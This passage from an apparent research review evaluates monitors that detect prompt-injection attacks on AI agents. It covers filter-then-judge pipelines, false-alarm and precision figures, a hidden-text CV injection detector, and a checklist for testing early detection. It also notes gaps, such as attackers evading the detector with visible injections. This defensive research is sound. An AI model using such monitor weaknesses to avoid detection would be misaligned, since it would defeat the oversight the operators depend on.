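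| Checks | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision | Sessions the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 0 |
| Judge only | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% | 100,000 |
| Filter, then judge, with unrelated errors | 81 | 100 | 45% | 5,085 |
| Filter, then judge, with shared errors | 81 | 999 | 7.5% | 5,085 |

The filter cuts the number of sessions the judge reads by about 95% and makes attacks 18 times as common among them, though it would be useless as an alarm for people. But the two together miss 19 attacks instead of 10. In the last row, the judge also flags 20% of the harmless sessions that the filter flagged, because the same features cause false alarms in both. Precision then falls to 7.5%, so the judge needs evidence that the filter lacks, such as the user's request.

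*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors were on safe runs, and that the monitors often gave true and false alarms similar scores. Looking at the highest-scoring alarms first may therefore not be enough.

Zhang and colleagues built a two-step check that works on real documents and costs about $0.0001 per CV. Simple rules look for tiny or invisible text and pass about 2% of CVs to GPT-5, which reads only the suspicious excerpts. Manual review of a sample suggested that 86.1% of the final alarms were real. The number of missed injections is less certain. The researchers found none in 100 CVs that this check and a second detector had both cleared, but a sample that small can't rule out injections in 3% of all the cleared CVs. That would be about 1,800 CVs, more than twice as many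 as the two detectors had found. The method also depends on the injection being hidden, and an attacker can write one in visible text.

Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many outputs the injection probes would send to a second check, given a million tool outputs of which 1% contained attacks. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 and the improved probe 74,000. With a stricter threshold in familiar applications, the improved probe would send 21,000 and still catch 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. More than half of those 21,000 would be false alarms, but checking them all at one second each would take about six hours, compared with 278 hours for the full million. The estimate assumes that the second check never misses an attack.

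To stop an attack early, the second check must also finish before the next tool call runs. A one-second delay may be acceptable for a few suspicious outputs.

### What a convincing test would contain

A test of early detection would need several things that the studies above supply only separately:

1. Harmless sessions from real work, including debugging and other tasks in which agents explore widely, with a false-alarm rate for each kind.
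2. A harmless twin for each attack, with the same task, tools and opening steps, and harmless text that looks like an injection.
3. Labels for the steps at which the jailbreak, the reconnaissance and the harm begin, with credit only for alarms that come after the attack starts and early enough to prevent the harm.
4. A check that sees each action before it runs and knows nothing about later steps.
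5. A threshold fixed in advance, then tested on new tasks, new tools and at least one dataset from another source.
6. Simple comparisons, such as a detector that sees only text lengths or word counts, to reveal whether the test has giveaways.
7. Attackers who know the check and can adjust to it.

The results should give the false-alarm rate per session, the lead time, and precision at several base rates. Abbasi and colleagues recommend base rates from 1% to 10%, but an operator whose agents are rarely attacked would also want precision at 0.1%.

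Testing at rates that low requires a large number of harmless sessions. If a check wrongly flagged ten of 10,000 harmless sessions, its measured false-alarm rate would be 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. StepShield's main results used 108 harmless sessions, and Abbasi and colleagues used 392 from AgentDojo.

An operator would still have to adjust the threshold to its own traffic, which it can do without examples of attacks. Kale and Vishwanath tried this in new applications, replacing each probe's training threshold with one that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs there. Both probes then sent fewer outputs to the second check. The share of successful attacks caught rose from 80% to 87% with the standard probe but fell from 82% to 74% with the improved one. An operator would have to stage attacks to find out whether the adjustment had raised or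 lowered its own detection rate.
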